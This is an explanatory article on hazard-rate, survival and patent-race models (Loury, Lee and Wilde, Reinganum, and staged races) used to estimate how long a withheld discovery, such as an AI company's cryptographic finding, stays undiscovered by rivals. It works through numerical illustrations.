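# Race and Hazard-Rate Models of How Long a Withheld Discovery Stays Undiscovered by Others

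## Hazard rates and the delay caused by withholding a discovery

A withheld discovery is one that its discoverer has not disclosed. Independent rediscovery happens when someone else finds the same thing through their own search, without a leak, theft or copying. Economists and security researchers model rediscovery as a random event whose rate depends on how many people search, what they spend and what tools they have. They use these models to estimate how long it will take someone else to make the discovery, expressed as a probability for each date.

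In December 2026, two AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government, restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The companies do not say whether they found the same weaknesses, so this may not be a case of independent rediscovery. They expect others to find such weaknesses too, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from similar discoveries. They plan to move their own systems to unaffected standards by the first half of 2027. Whether that is soon enough depends partly on how long others take to find the weaknesses.

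### Four routes out of secrecy

Outsiders can obtain a withheld discovery by rediscovering it, by reverse engineering a product that uses it, through a leak or theft, or by waiting for the discoverer to release it.

The law already separates these routes. Under the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), theft, bribery and espionage are improper means of acquiring a trade secret, while reverse engineering and independent derivation are lawful. Searle (2021), in *The economic and innovation impacts of trade secrets*, a review for the UK's Intellectual Property Office, names misappropriation, independent discovery and reverse engineering as the weak points of secrecy. Searle also calls the empirical evidence weak, since firms are reluctant to discuss their secrets.

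The discoverer has very different amounts of control over the four. Better security reduces leaks and theft. The scope for reverse engineering depends on how much the product reveals, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), calls observability. A subtle trick in training an AI system may leave no visible trace in the finished system, whereas outsiders easily noticed and copied the idea of "reasoning models". The discoverer chooses the release date but has almost no control over independent rediscovery.

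Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked respondents in 130 lines of business to rate the effectiveness of different ways of learning about a rival's new technology, on a scale from 1 to 7. Independent research and development rated highest, at 5.00 for products and 4.76 for processes. Reverse engineering scored 4.83 for products but only 4.07 for processes, which are harder to inspect from outside. Hiring the innovator's research staff scored about 4, and conversations with its employees scored 3.64. These ratings measure how effective each method is, not how often firms learn that way. Independent research and development is also a broader category than independent rediscovery, since it could include research aimed at working out what a competitor had done.

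### The hazard rate and the survival function

To turn the routes into waiting times one needs the hazard rate: the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Let T be the time, counted from the original discovery, at which the first outsider obtains the finding. The hazard rate at time t is

h(t) = limit, as Δ shrinks to zero, of P(t < T ≤ t + Δ, given T > t) / Δ.

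Adding up the hazard from time zero to time t (formally, integrating it) gives the cumulative hazard, H(t). The survival function S(t) is the probability that the event has not happened by time t, so here it is the probability that no outsider has the finding yet. The two are tied together by

S(t) = exp(−H(t)).

The exponential arises because the hazard acts only on the probability that the secret is still intact. Over a short interval Δ, that probability shrinks by the fraction h(t)Δ, and the next interval's fraction is taken from the smaller remainder. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of pauses in AI development, Gan (2026) gives an example in which the event is an AI catastrophe. A hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12, but the probability of the event is about 11%. The gap widens at higher rates, and a hazard rate can exceed 1 a year, although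 a probability cannot exceed 1.

Suppose, for illustration, that the hazard of losing a secret is constant at 0.25 a year. Then S(t) = exp(−0.25t), and the chance that an outsider has the finding within one year is 1 − exp(−0.25), or 22%. The median wait is ln 2 / 0.25, about 2.8 years, and the mean is 1 / 0.25, or 4 years. The mean is larger because a minority of secrets last a very long time, so that 8% are still intact after ten years. A discoverer who counts on having the mean wait of four years has a 63% chance of losing the secret sooner.

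A constant hazard rate is memoryless, meaning that it does not depend on the time or effort already spent. If three years pass without anyone else making the discovery, the expected further wait is still four years. This assumption simplifies calculation but is often hard to believe, because searchers (the people, firms, laboratories or AI systems that might make the discovery) usually learn as they go.

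The survival formula also works when the hazard rate changes over time. If the hazard is 0.1 a year for two years and 0.5 a year for the next two, the cumulative hazard after four years is 1.2, so the secret has a 30% chance of lasting that long. A steady 0.3 a year gives the same 30%, but the chance that the secret is still intact after two years is 82% with the rising rate and 55% with the steady one.

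### Why the rates of separate routes add

A secret lasts until time t only if every route has failed up to then. If the routes are independent of one another, the probability that all have failed is the product of their separate survival probabilities, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents:

exp(−at) × exp(−bt) = exp(−(a + b)t).

Two independent routes with rates a and b act together like a single route with rate a + b. Economic models of patent races, in which rivals spend on research and the first to succeed takes the prize, rely on this property. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) gives each firm a random completion date with a constant hazard rate that depends on how much the firm invests. With n identical firms, each at rate h, the first success comes at rate nh, and the mean wait for it is 1/(nh).

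As an illustration, if four rivals each have a rediscovery rate of 0.1 a year, leaks and theft add 0.2, and reverse engineering adds 0.1, the total rate is 0.7 a year. Four is a reasonable starting number because respondents to the survey by Levin and colleagues typically thought that three to five firms could duplicate a major innovation.

| Routes still open (illustrative rates) | Total rate per year | Mean wait | Chance of loss within one year |
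|---|---|---|---|
| Rediscovery, leaks, reverse engineering | 0.7 | 1.4 years | 50% |
| Rediscovery, reverse engineering | 0.5 | 2.0 years | 39% |
| Rediscovery only | 0.4 | 2.5 years | 33% |

Leaks are the largest single hazard in this example, at twice the rate of any one rival. Stopping all leaks lengthens the mean wait by only about seven months, from 1.4 to 2 years. If the product also revealed nothing, the mean wait would still be only 2.5 years, because the four rivals would still be searching. Security adds the most delay when there are few rivals. With one rival instead of four, stopping all leaks would lengthen the mean wait from 2.5 to 5 years.

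The discoverer's own release is a decision and usually has a date, so it fits into the model slightly differently. If the discoverer plans to publish after two years and the other routes total 0.7 a year, the chance that the finding is still secret on the planned day is exp(−1.4), or 25%. The mean time until an outsider has the finding, by whatever route, falls to about 1.1 years.

These calculations assume that leaks and rediscovery are independent, and the leak-proofing calculation depends most on that assumption. Medical statisticians face the same problem when they estimate how long patients would live if one cause of death disappeared. *Flexible parametric modelling of cause-specific hazards to estimate cumulative incidence functions* explains that a single cause's hazard can be read as describing a hypothetical world without the other causes only if the causes are independent, and often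 they are not. The assumption could easily fail for secrets too. A rival that can no longer steal a result may put the money into its own research, which raises the rediscovery rate. But a partial leak, such as the news that a discovery is possible, can speed up an honest search, so stopping leaks can also slow rediscovery. The figure of 2 years could therefore be too high or too low.

### Delay as a difference between two worlds

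The delay caused by withholding a discovery is how much later rivals obtain it than they would have if it had been published. This differs from the wait until an outsider obtains the secret because it compares two scenarios, only one of which happens. Trade secret law involves a similar comparison. *How trade secrecy law generates innovative know-how* argues that the proper compensation for a stolen secret is the lost lead time, meaning the time a routine engineer would have needed to reverse engineer it honestly.

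In the world with publication, rivals do not have a working version on day one. They have to notice the result, understand it, rebuild it and fit it to their own equipment. Call this absorption time A. Let T now be the time at which one particular rival would have a working version through its own research. If the discoverer publishes, the rival has one at time A, or at T if its own work gets there first (assuming that it carries on with that work). The delay is then T − A when T is the larger, and zero otherwise. With a constant rediscovery rate r,

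mean delay = exp(−rA) / r.

The first factor, exp(−rA), is the probability that the rival still lacks the finding when absorption would have been complete. The second, 1/r, is the expected further wait from that point, which is the same as at the start because the hazard rate is constant.

With an illustrative rate of 0.5 a year, the mean wait is 2 years. If absorption takes one year, the mean delay is 1.2 years, and in 39% of cases there is no delay because the rival would have had its own version within that year. If absorption takes three years, the mean delay drops to about five months. A rival that steals the finding, by contrast, must still absorb it. If that takes as long as absorbing a publication, the two lags cancel and the delay equals the full time until the theft.

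The available estimates of how long absorption takes are old and indirect. Levin and colleagues found that firms typically took one to three years to duplicate a competitor's major innovation, and six to twelve months to duplicate a typical unpatented one. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, which traces citations to scientific papers in the US economy, puts the most common lag at 3.3 years between firms and about three years between universities. Citation lags include the time the citing scientists took to do and write up their own work, so they probably overstate the time needed just to use a result.

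Absorption also depends on who the rival is. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen recipe for training an AI system is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out. A rival without these would get little from publication either, so withholding the discovery hardly delays that rival. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also note that something better can supersede a technique, in which case the secret stops mattering before anyone rediscovers it.

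The gap between a leader and a follower in a field forms while knowledge is flowing between them, so it can be much shorter than the delay for a follower that has to work alone. In Gan's model, the follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, meaning knowledge transferred from the leader. In a scenario whose numbers are assumed, not estimated, the follower is six months behind and diffusion supplies 81% of its initial progress. If the leader halted, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. Cutting diffusion would lengthen the catch-up further.

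### The first rediscovery, a particular rival and general publication

"The secret will last two and a half years" can refer to several different events. In the illustrative example without leaks or reverse engineering, 2.5 years is the mean wait until the first of the four rivals rediscovers the finding. The mean wait for any particular rival is 10 years. If each rival keeps its success to itself, the mean wait until all four have the finding is nearly 21 years.

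Which of these matters depends on what the discoverer is worried about. For a flaw in widely used cryptography it is the first capable attacker, whoever that may be. A company guarding a commercial lead may care mostly about its closest competitor. (Whether the delay does good or harm is a separate calculation.)

The chance that a named rival is the first outsider to obtain the finding is its own rate divided by the total rate. With all routes open, that is 0.1/0.7, or one in seven. The chance also depends on the other rates. If the rate of leaks doubles, the named rival becomes less likely to be first, even though its own research has not changed. Similarly, *Estimation of the adjusted cause‐specific cumulative probability using flexible regression models* explains that the probability of dying from one cause by a given date depends on the hazards of all causes.

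General publication comes later still, since a rediscoverer may also keep quiet. Suppose, again for illustration, that each of the four rivals has a probability of one half of publishing as soon as they make the discovery, and otherwise never publishes. The median wait for the first rediscovery is 1.7 years, but the median wait for the first publication is 3.8 years, and there is a one in sixteen chance that none of the four ever publishes. Using the first publication to date the end of a secret therefore tends to give a date that is too late.

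## Races in which the discovery rate depends on the number of searchers and their spending

The examples so far used a rediscovery rate of 0.1 a year for each rival, without explaining where that rate comes from. A laboratory's chance of finding something depends on how much it spends on the search, which in turn depends on how many others it expects to be searching. Economists worked out this dependence for patent races around 1980. Their races end when the first firm succeeds, but when a discovery is withheld, the others may keep searching, so the models must be changed before they apply to secrets.

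### A single payment at the start

In Loury's model, each of n identical firms makes a single payment, x, at the start, which sets its constant hazard rate, h(x). A larger payment gives a higher rate, with diminishing returns beyond some point. The first firm to succeed gets a prize worth V at that moment, and the others get nothing.

Each firm's rivals matter to it only through their combined hazard rate, a. The chance that nobody has succeeded by time t is exp(−(a + h)t), the firm itself succeeds at rate h, and with a discount rate of r a prize at time t is worth V exp(−rt) today. Adding up over all dates gives

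expected profit = V h(x) / (a + r + h(x)) − x.

Without discounting, the fraction multiplying V would be h/(a + h), which is the firm's chance of winning. Discounting lowers the expected prize exactly as an extra rival with hazard rate r would.

The firm should keep adding money as long as another dollar raises the expected prize by more than a dollar. At the best level of x, it raises it by exactly one:

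V h′(x)(a + r) / (a + r + h(x))² = 1,

where h′(x) is the extra hazard that one more dollar buys. An extra rival raises a. If a + r is already larger than the firm's own rate h, this makes the left-hand side smaller, because someone else is now more likely to get there first, and the firm cuts its spending. With two or more identical firms a is always at least as large as h, so each extra rival makes every firm spend less.

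The first success still comes sooner on average when an extra firm joins the race. Loury assumes that the race is stable, meaning roughly that when one firm spends a little more, the others cut back only slightly. The extra firm then adds more to the total rate, nh, than the others take away, so the mean wait, 1/(nh), falls.

### Spending that stops when someone succeeds

Loury's firms cannot get their money back if a rival wins the next day. Lee and Wilde (1980) changed this in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*. In their version x is spending per year, which each firm pays until someone succeeds. The expected discounted cost is x/(a + r + h(x)), so that

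expected profit = (V h(x) − x) / (a + r + h(x)).

The condition for the best x is now (a + r)(V h′ − 1) = h − x h′. It is easier to interpret if Π stands for the expected profit, because the same condition then becomes

h′(x)(V − Π) = 1.

A firm that succeeds receives V but gives up its place in the race, which was worth Π, so its net gain is V − Π. Spending one more dollar a year raises its rate of success by h′. An extra rival lowers Π, which increases the net gain from success, so each firm spends more. The total discovery rate therefore rises both because there are more firms and because each firm's own rate is higher.

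Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, attributes the two models' different results to their assumptions about costs. In Loury's model, an extra rival lowers a firm's expected reward but leaves its expected cost unchanged. In Lee and Wilde's, it lowers both, because firms spend only until the race ends and an extra rival makes it end sooner. Reinganum considers Lee and Wilde's assumption more realistic, since firms can stop spending when a rival takes the patent.

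The example in the table uses a prize of $100 million, a discount rate of 5% a year and h(x) = 0.04√x, where x is in millions of dollars.

| Model | Firms | Spending per firm | Hazard rate per firm | Mean wait for first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loury | 2 | $12.2 million, once | 0.140 | 3.6 years |
| Loury | 5 | $7.5 million, once | 0.109 | 1.8 years |
| Lee and Wilde | 2 | $2.4 million a year | 0.063 | 8.0 years |
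| Lee and Wilde | 5 | $3.3 million a year | 0.072 | 2.8 years |

The waits in the two models cannot be compared directly, because the same formula converts a single payment into a hazard rate in Loury's model and a yearly payment into one in Lee and Wilde's. The useful comparison is how much each wait changes when the number of firms rises from two to five. In Loury's model, the wait would fall to 1.4 years if each firm spent as much as it did when there were two, but each spends less, so the wait falls only to 1.8 years. In Lee and Wilde's model, each firm spends a third more, and the wait falls by almost two thirds.

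### Spending that varies over time

Reinganum's own model lets firms change their spending during the race. Each firm chooses how fast to accumulate knowledge, and the cost rises with the square of that rate. The amount of knowledge needed for the discovery is unknown, and until the discovery is made, each additional unit is equally likely to produce it. A firm's hazard rate is therefore proportional to how fast it is currently accumulating knowledge, and its past effort gives it no advantage. All firms give up at a fixed date if none has succeeded.

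In Reinganum's model, when the winner gets a perfect patent, each firm's effort and hazard rate rise steadily until the final date. This is partly because the model makes the simplifying assumption that the prize has the same present value whenever a firm wins it, while the present cost of effort falls the longer a firm delays it. The rediscovery rate can therefore rise because of firms' spending plans alone, even if the search gets no easier. Adding a rival raises every firm's effort at every date before the last, which agrees with Lee and Wilde.

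The result can change when the patent is imperfect. Reinganum adds a smaller prize for imitators, who can copy the winner immediately and for free, and finds that the larger this prize is, the less effort each firm makes. In one example, imitators earn as much as the innovator, and all the firms then compete in the same market. In this example, an extra rival lowers each firm's effort and, by Reinganum's formulas, total effort too, so the first success comes later.

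A withheld discovery falls between these cases. No patent stops a second finder from using it, but nobody can copy it while it stays secret, so a later finder has to pay for its own search. That gives firms more reason to search than in Reinganum's example with free copying.

### Why races can involve too much spending

A firm that spends more in a race gains partly by improving its chance of taking a prize that a rival would otherwise have won, which is no gain to the firms as a group. *Distributional Competition* (2026), which studies such races, contrasts the firm, which values the whole prize, with a planner, who values only how much sooner the discovery comes than it would have come from rivals. Loury finds that, if the prize equals the discovery's value to society, each firm in a race with a fixed number of firms invests more than is socially optimal.

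If the five firms in the illustration of Loury's model agreed to maximise their joint profit, each would pay $1.4 million instead of $7.5 million, and the mean wait for the first success would be 4.2 years instead of 1.8.

The number of firms also responds to the prize. In Hunt's (2001) *Patentability, Industry Structure, and Innovation*, firms enter the race until expected profit just covers the fixed cost of setting up a laboratory. Loury shows that free entry can bring in more firms than is socially optimal, at least when small research programmes have increasing returns. The number of searchers is therefore not really a fixed input when estimating how long a secret will last, because a larger prize makes each searcher spend more and may attract others.

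If a discovery is worth much more to society than V, firms in a race can spend too much relative to the prize and still spend too little for society. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006), a survey of the economics of competition and innovation, reports that studies find a higher return to society from research than to the firms that pay for it. Only the speed of the research affects how long a secret lasts, and firms racing for a prize will tend to be faster than the same firms working under a joint plan.

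### The gap between the first and second success

In all of these models the race is over once someone succeeds. Suppose instead that the winner hides its success and the others carry on as before. With n identical searchers, the first success takes 1/(nh) on average. That leaves n − 1 searchers, each still with rate h. Because their hazard rates are memoryless, the wait starts again from zero. The second success therefore takes a further

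1 / ((n − 1)h)

on average. With five searchers and an illustrative rate of 0.1 a year each, the first success takes 2 years and the second another 2.5.

The average gap between the first and second discoveries is n/(n − 1) times the average wait for the first, where n is the number of searchers. The gap is twice as long as the wait with two searchers and about 5% longer with twenty, so in a crowded field a secret should last roughly as long as the field took, on average, to make the discovery.

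This describes averages, and a single race is a poor guide to them. In the example with five searchers, the first success comes within two and a half months in one race in ten, and after more than 4.6 years in another one in ten. If the rates really are 0.1, the expected gap is 2.5 years in both cases.

Hiding the success also means that the other firms keep spending. In the five-firm illustration of Lee and Wilde's model, the four remaining firms would each spend $3.3 million a year for an average of 3.5 years before one of them succeeded. Their total would be about $45 million, the same as the five firms' expected spending on the first discovery, because with constant rates the expected spending per success is x/h however many firms are searching.

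The formula for the gap depends heavily on the assumption that success times follow an exponential distribution, so that a searcher's chance of success does not depend on how long it has already searched. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, points out that under this assumption, what a firm has learned has no effect on its behaviour in the models of Loury, Lee and Wilde, and Reinganum. Multi-stage races relax the assumption by making firms complete several steps in turn. If searchers do learn as they go, the four who remain are already well advanced when the first one succeeds, and the gap is probably shorter than 2.5 years.

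### Unequal searchers

Searchers differ in budget and skill. If searcher i has rate hᵢ and all the rates add up to H, searcher i comes first with probability hᵢ/H. Once i has succeeded, the others have a combined rate of H − hᵢ, so the mean time until one of them also succeeds is 1/(H − hᵢ).

If one strong searcher has an illustrative rate of 0.3 a year and four weak ones have 0.05 each, the total rate is 0.5, as with five equal searchers, and the mean wait for the first success is still 2 years. The gap between the first and second success now depends on who succeeds first.

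| First to succeed | Chance of being first | Combined rate of the others | Mean gap | Chance of rediscovery within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The strong searcher | 60% | 0.20 | 5.0 years | 18% |
| One of the weak searchers | 40% | 0.45 | 2.2 years | 36% |

Averaged over the two cases, the gap is 3.9 years, compared with 2.5 years for equal searchers. For a given total rate and number of searchers, equal rates always give the shortest average gap. If one laboratory does most of the effective searching and also made the discovery, counting the laboratories in the field can therefore make the secret look less safe than it is. A small laboratory that makes the discovery first is in a much worse position. In this example, the strong searcher has a two in three chance of being the next to succeed, and it may also be the rival best able to use the finding.

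The largest firm in a market does not necessarily search the hardest. Gilbert describes the replacement effect, in which a monopolist that invents something better gives up the profits from its old technology, while a newcomer has no such profits to lose. In a model with exponential discovery times, the incumbent spends less than its challenger when the invention is drastic, meaning so much better that the old technology no longer limits what the new technology's owner can charge. Gilbert adds that the incumbent can spend more than the challenger if the old technology remains a close substitute. Market share is thus a weak basis for estimating discovery rates, and research spending on the problem would be a better one.

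### Whether rivals carry on searching

The gap calculation assumes that rivals do not know about the first success. This is plausible in several industries, at least for a while. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) bases its model on the observation that companies may not see a competitor's breakthrough, or even the start of its mass production. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of competing AI firms, assumes that others see a firm's internal achievements only after a deployment lag.

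Once the success is visible, rivals could react in opposite ways. Gilbert gives a case in which they should give up. If two firms with the same new process would compete away all the profit from it, no rational second firm would pay to develop it after seeing the first succeed. The first firm then has the market to itself without a patent. Keeping quiet can shorten that firm's lead, because its rivals keep looking for something they would have abandoned if they had known of its success.

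Suppose that four rivals each have a discovery rate of 0.1 per year and that a product reveals the discovery after one year. There is a 33% chance that at least one rival has made the discovery by then. If the rivals would all give up once they saw the product, there is a 67% chance that none of them ever makes it. If they would double their efforts instead, the mean gap before one of them makes it is 1.7 years, compared with 2.5 years if they never found out. Assuming that rivals stay unaware can therefore make the estimated gap too short or too long, and the assumption matters most when a product is likely to reveal the discovery soon.

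Even without any news, a rival that understands the race might suspect that another searcher has already made the discovery. If it has searched for two years against four others, each with a discovery rate of 0.1 per year, and would not have heard of a success, it should put the chance that at least one of them has succeeded at 55%. Whether it then slows its search depends on what it could gain by coming second.

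Some theoretical work supports the idea that firms keep going when they cannot see each other clearly. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms developing a technology that could cause a disaster. At high levels of risk, each firm would prefer to stop if the other did. If each learns only after a long delay that its rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops. If each learns immediately, the race can go only so far. The model bears on withheld discoveries only indirectly, because the hidden event is a rival stopping rather than succeeding.

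*Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) finds that if the firms in Loury's race are very patient and invest one after another, they invest more in total when later firms can see what earlier ones have spent. Early firms spend more to discourage later ones, and later firms cut their spending by less than that increase. On this account, a field would search somewhat more slowly if firms hid their research budgets, as opposed to their discoveries.

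### What a second finder still gains

In a patent race, the second firm to succeed gets nothing. If there is no patent, the second firm can still use its discovery but may have lost some of the benefit. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a commercial prize of this kind, in which each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning against a rival by a fixed factor. If that factor were about 1.1, a laboratory with a year's lead over its only rival would have odds of roughly 3.3 to 1, and the rival would still have a 23% chance of winning. With a much larger factor, the leader would almost always win, and a laboratory that suspected it was behind would have little reason to continue.

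Some discoveries are worth almost as much to the second finder as to the first. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw in a rival state's encryption can read the messages even if another agency found the flaw earlier, provided nobody has repaired it. Its prize is V either way, so the number of other searchers does not affect how much it should spend. It should spend as much as the only firm in Lee and Wilde's model would, with a set to zero.

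With the same illustrative prize, discount rate and formula for h, a lone searcher spends $1.7 million a year and has a hazard rate of 0.052, compared with $3.3 million and 0.072 for each firm in the five-firm patent race. The lone searcher spends less because it has no rival to beat. If each of the five firms searches at the lone searcher's rate, the mean gap between first and second success is 4.8 years, compared with 3.5 years at the patent-race rate.

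A prize that remains available after the first success keeps searchers from giving up, but it also removes the pressure to be first, so it does not by itself mean rapid rediscovery. Which effect is larger depends on how likely searchers would otherwise have been to quit.

### Whether the searchers' rates add up

The formula 1/((n − 1)h) also assumes that the searchers are independent. If they all use the same published results and try the same approach, one laboratory's success suggests that the approach works and that the others may succeed soon. The true gap would then be shorter than the formula gives.

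A second problem works in the opposite direction. Loury's model includes the duplicated spending of firms that look for the same thing when only one can win, but it still adds every firm's discovery rate to the total in full. If five laboratories test many of the same ideas, the fifth adds much less than the first did. Suppose the total rate grows with the square root of the number of searchers, so that one searcher has a rate of 0.1 per year and four together have 0.2. Four rivals then take 5 years on average to make the second discovery, twice as long as when their rates add in full.

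Searchers may also compete for the same scarce inputs, such as specialised chips or experienced researchers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* avoids this by holding each laboratory's computing power fixed as the number of laboratories changes. If instead a fixed stock of resources supports a total discovery rate of 0.5 a year, however many laboratories share it equally, the first success takes 2 years on average. The average gap before the second is 4 years with two laboratories, 2.5 with five and 2.2 with ten. Splitting the same resources among more laboratories therefore shortens the time a withheld discovery stays secret without speeding up the original discovery, because the discoverer accounted for a smaller part of the search and more of it continues without them.

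## Discovery rates that rise with accumulated knowledge and better inputs

In the memoryless patent race models of Loury, Lee and Wilde, and Reinganum, past work does not raise a firm's chance of discovery, so no firm can be ahead of another. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, concludes that these are not really models of races.

Most research is at least partly cumulative, and economists have built several models in which past work does count.

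### How searchers get ahead

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) makes the hazard rate rise with experience, measured as the time a firm has spent on research. It also analyses a two-stage race, in which a firm has to make a preliminary discovery before it can start on the patentable design. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) also has two stages, but lets each firm choose how hard to work at each point.

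Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, remove chance. Two firms start at given distances from a finishing line and take turns paying for progress towards it. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) reintroduces chance, so a firm's effort affects how soon it is likely to advance but does not guarantee an advance.

Doraszelski keeps a single random discovery and gives each firm a stock of knowledge, z. The firm's hazard rate is

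h = λu + γz^ψ,

where u is its current research effort, λ and γ measure how much current effort and past knowledge contribute, and ψ determines whether extra knowledge has diminishing or increasing returns. The stock grows with effort and loses a fraction δ each year, for example because experienced staff leave. If γ is zero, the race is memoryless again.

In a model of this kind, a rival's past research affects how long it will take to make the discovery. Suppose a rival's current work gives it a hazard rate of 0.1 a year, and its knowledge will eventually add another 0.3 if it keeps up the same effort. Suppose also that returns to knowledge are constant and that knowledge depreciates at 20% a year, the rate in Doraszelski's main examples. The median wait is then 3.7 years for a rival that starts from nothing, and 1.7 years for one that has already searched for decades and so has the full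 rate of 0.4 from the beginning.

### Whether a searcher that is behind gives up

Fudenberg and colleagues consider a prize large enough to pay for one firm's research but not for two firms racing to the end. If one firm starts even slightly earlier, the other drops out at once. Research loses money at first and becomes worthwhile only as experience raises the hazard rate. The leader will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival, and after that it will never leave. The follower would then have to quit, having spent money for nothing, so it does better to quit immediately.

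This argument requires that the follower cannot overtake and that each firm knows where the other stands. In the two-stage version, a follower can make the preliminary discovery first by luck, so it may stay in the race for a while. In a third version, Fudenberg and colleagues let firms see each other's effort only after a delay. A follower one step behind may then try to catch up before the leader can react, while a follower two steps behind drops out. The shorter the delay, the smaller the lead that makes the follower drop out. Hidden progress therefore tends to keep more searchers in the race, which makes rediscovery more likely.

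Describing the 1985 model with Harris, Vickers lists three advantages a firm can have besides being closer to the finish: valuing the prize more, being more patient and making progress more cheaply. In one worked example, progress is a power of spending. If progress grows with the square root of spending and the firms are equally patient, a firm that values the prize four times as much as its rival can be almost twice as far from the finish and still make the rival give up. Harris and Vickers found that the winner then often behaves exactly as if it had no rival.

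When progress is uncertain, a follower may slow down instead of quitting. Vickers calculates that in a three-stage race between two firms, a firm with two stages left puts in about 30% less effort when its rival has one left than when both have two. A firm with three stages left puts in less than a quarter as much effort when its rival has one left as when both have three. A firm with one stage left beats a rival with two left about 80% of the time.

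Grossman and Shapiro find a similar pattern in simulations. The firm that takes the lead usually speeds up, while the other slows down or drops out. The follower is most likely to drop out if the fixed cost of running a laboratory is high or the prize is small. If the follower catches up, both firms work harder than before.

Doraszelski reaches the opposite conclusion about followers. A firm with a large stock of knowledge may succeed without much more spending, so it can cut back, while a firm with little knowledge cannot. When the hazard rate rises in proportion to knowledge, the follower spends more than the leader across the wide range of cases computed. With increasing returns to knowledge, the follower may have to build up a reasonable stock before it starts to outspend the leader. The extra spending does not usually make up for a large deficit in knowledge. In one example, the leader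 starts with one and a half times its long-run stock of knowledge and the follower starts with none. The follower spends more throughout, but the leader still wins about 72% of the time.

The evidence does not settle which pattern is more common. A laboratory test of the 1987 model, also titled *Racing with uncertainty*, found only limited support for it. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were fairly close behind, and the race did not come to resemble a monopoly as the gap widened. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), another experiment, found that average effort was highest when the players were tied, which fits the staged models better than Doraszelski's. Doraszelski cites studies of high-end computers and disk drives in which firms that had fallen behind tried harder to innovate. But firms in those industries compete over one product generation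 after another, so a firm that is losing one race has a reason to prepare for the next, which may not be true when the race is for a single discovery.

It seems reasonable to assume that a rival slightly behind the discoverer will keep working at about the same pace. If a rival knows it is far behind, it is unclear from the theory and the evidence whether it will speed up or slow down.

### The gap between two searchers who work in stages

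Suppose two searchers start together and each needs one year on average to make the discovery. If the discovery is a single random event, each has a constant hazard rate of 1 per year. On average, the first success comes after six months and the second comes a year later.

Now divide the work into k equal stages, each of which takes 1/k years on average and is itself memoryless. The total time then follows a gamma distribution, which has a shape parameter and a scale parameter. In the form given by NIST's *Gamma*, a page of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, its density here is

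f(t) = k^k t^(k−1) exp(−kt) / (k − 1)!.

The mean is still one year, but the standard deviation is 1/√k years, so the searchers' finishing times are closer together when there are more stages. If both keep working until they succeed, the mean gap between them is the mean difference between two independent draws from this distribution:

mean gap = 2 × (2k)! / (4^k (k!)²) years.

For large k this is roughly 2/√(πk), so it takes four times as many stages to halve the gap.

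The formula describes a race that works like tossing a coin until one side has come up k times, because each searcher is equally likely to be the next to finish a stage. With four stages, the other side has by then come up 1.8 times on average. The second searcher therefore has an average of 2.2 stages left, which take 0.55 years at three months a stage.

| Number of equal stages | Mean wait for first success | Average number of stages the second searcher has left | Mean gap | Chance that the gap exceeds a year |
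|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 years | 1 | 1 year | 37% |
| 4 | 0.73 years | 2.2 | 0.55 years | 15% |
| 16 | 0.86 years | 4.5 | 0.28 years | Under 1% |

Adding stages mainly makes long-lasting secrets rarer. Going from one stage to four cuts the chance that the secret lasts more than two years from 14% to 1%, but only raises the chance that the second searcher succeeds within a month of the first from 8% to 10%.

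With four stages, a searcher's hazard rate rises over time. It is zero at the start, 0.8 per year after six months and 1.8 after a year, and it eventually approaches 4, the rate of a single stage. When stages have unequal rates, the hazard approaches that of the slowest, as *Lecture 21* (Iyer, 2013) shows for two stages. A searcher who has failed for a year has probably completed some of the stages and expects to need only another five months, whereas a memoryless searcher would still expect to need a full year. A secret that has already lasted a long time may therefore soon be discovered by others, unless the long wait is a sign that the problem is harder than people thought.

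With more than two searchers, the effect depends on whether one holds fixed the average time each searcher needs or the average time to the first success. In the earlier example of five searchers with a rate of 0.1 a year each, the first success took 2 years on average and the second another 2.5. If each searcher still needs ten years on average but has to complete four stages, the first success takes 5 years and the second another 2.3, so the gap barely changes. But if the stages are short enough for the first success to come after 2 years, as before, the gap is only about 11 months. This second comparison applies when someone knows how long a field took to make a discovery, but not how long each searcher would have needed. For cumulative research, the rule that a secret in a crowded field lasts about as long as the field took to make the discovery is therefore likely to greatly overestimate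 how long the secret will last.

The gap is shorter still if the searchers share their intermediate results. Suppose that whichever searcher first completes each of the first three stages publishes the result at once, and the other can use it immediately. The two then always begin the last stage together. If the winner withholds only the final result, the mean gap is three months, the average length of one stage, instead of 0.55 years.

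The gap is longer when the follower becomes discouraged. If both firms in a three-stage race kept a steady pace, the loser would have 1.9 stages left on average when the winner finished, and in 25% of races it would not have completed any. With the effort levels that Vickers calculates, the loser has 2.2 stages left on average and has completed none in 44% of races. A follower that works harder than the leader, as in Doraszelski's model, would shorten the gap.

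As the number of stages grows, luck matters less and the searchers' starting dates and speeds matter more. With 16 stages, a rival that starts a year after the discoverer and works at the same speed will finish about a year later on average. For research with many steps, learning when rivals began may therefore be more useful than estimating more precisely how random their progress is.

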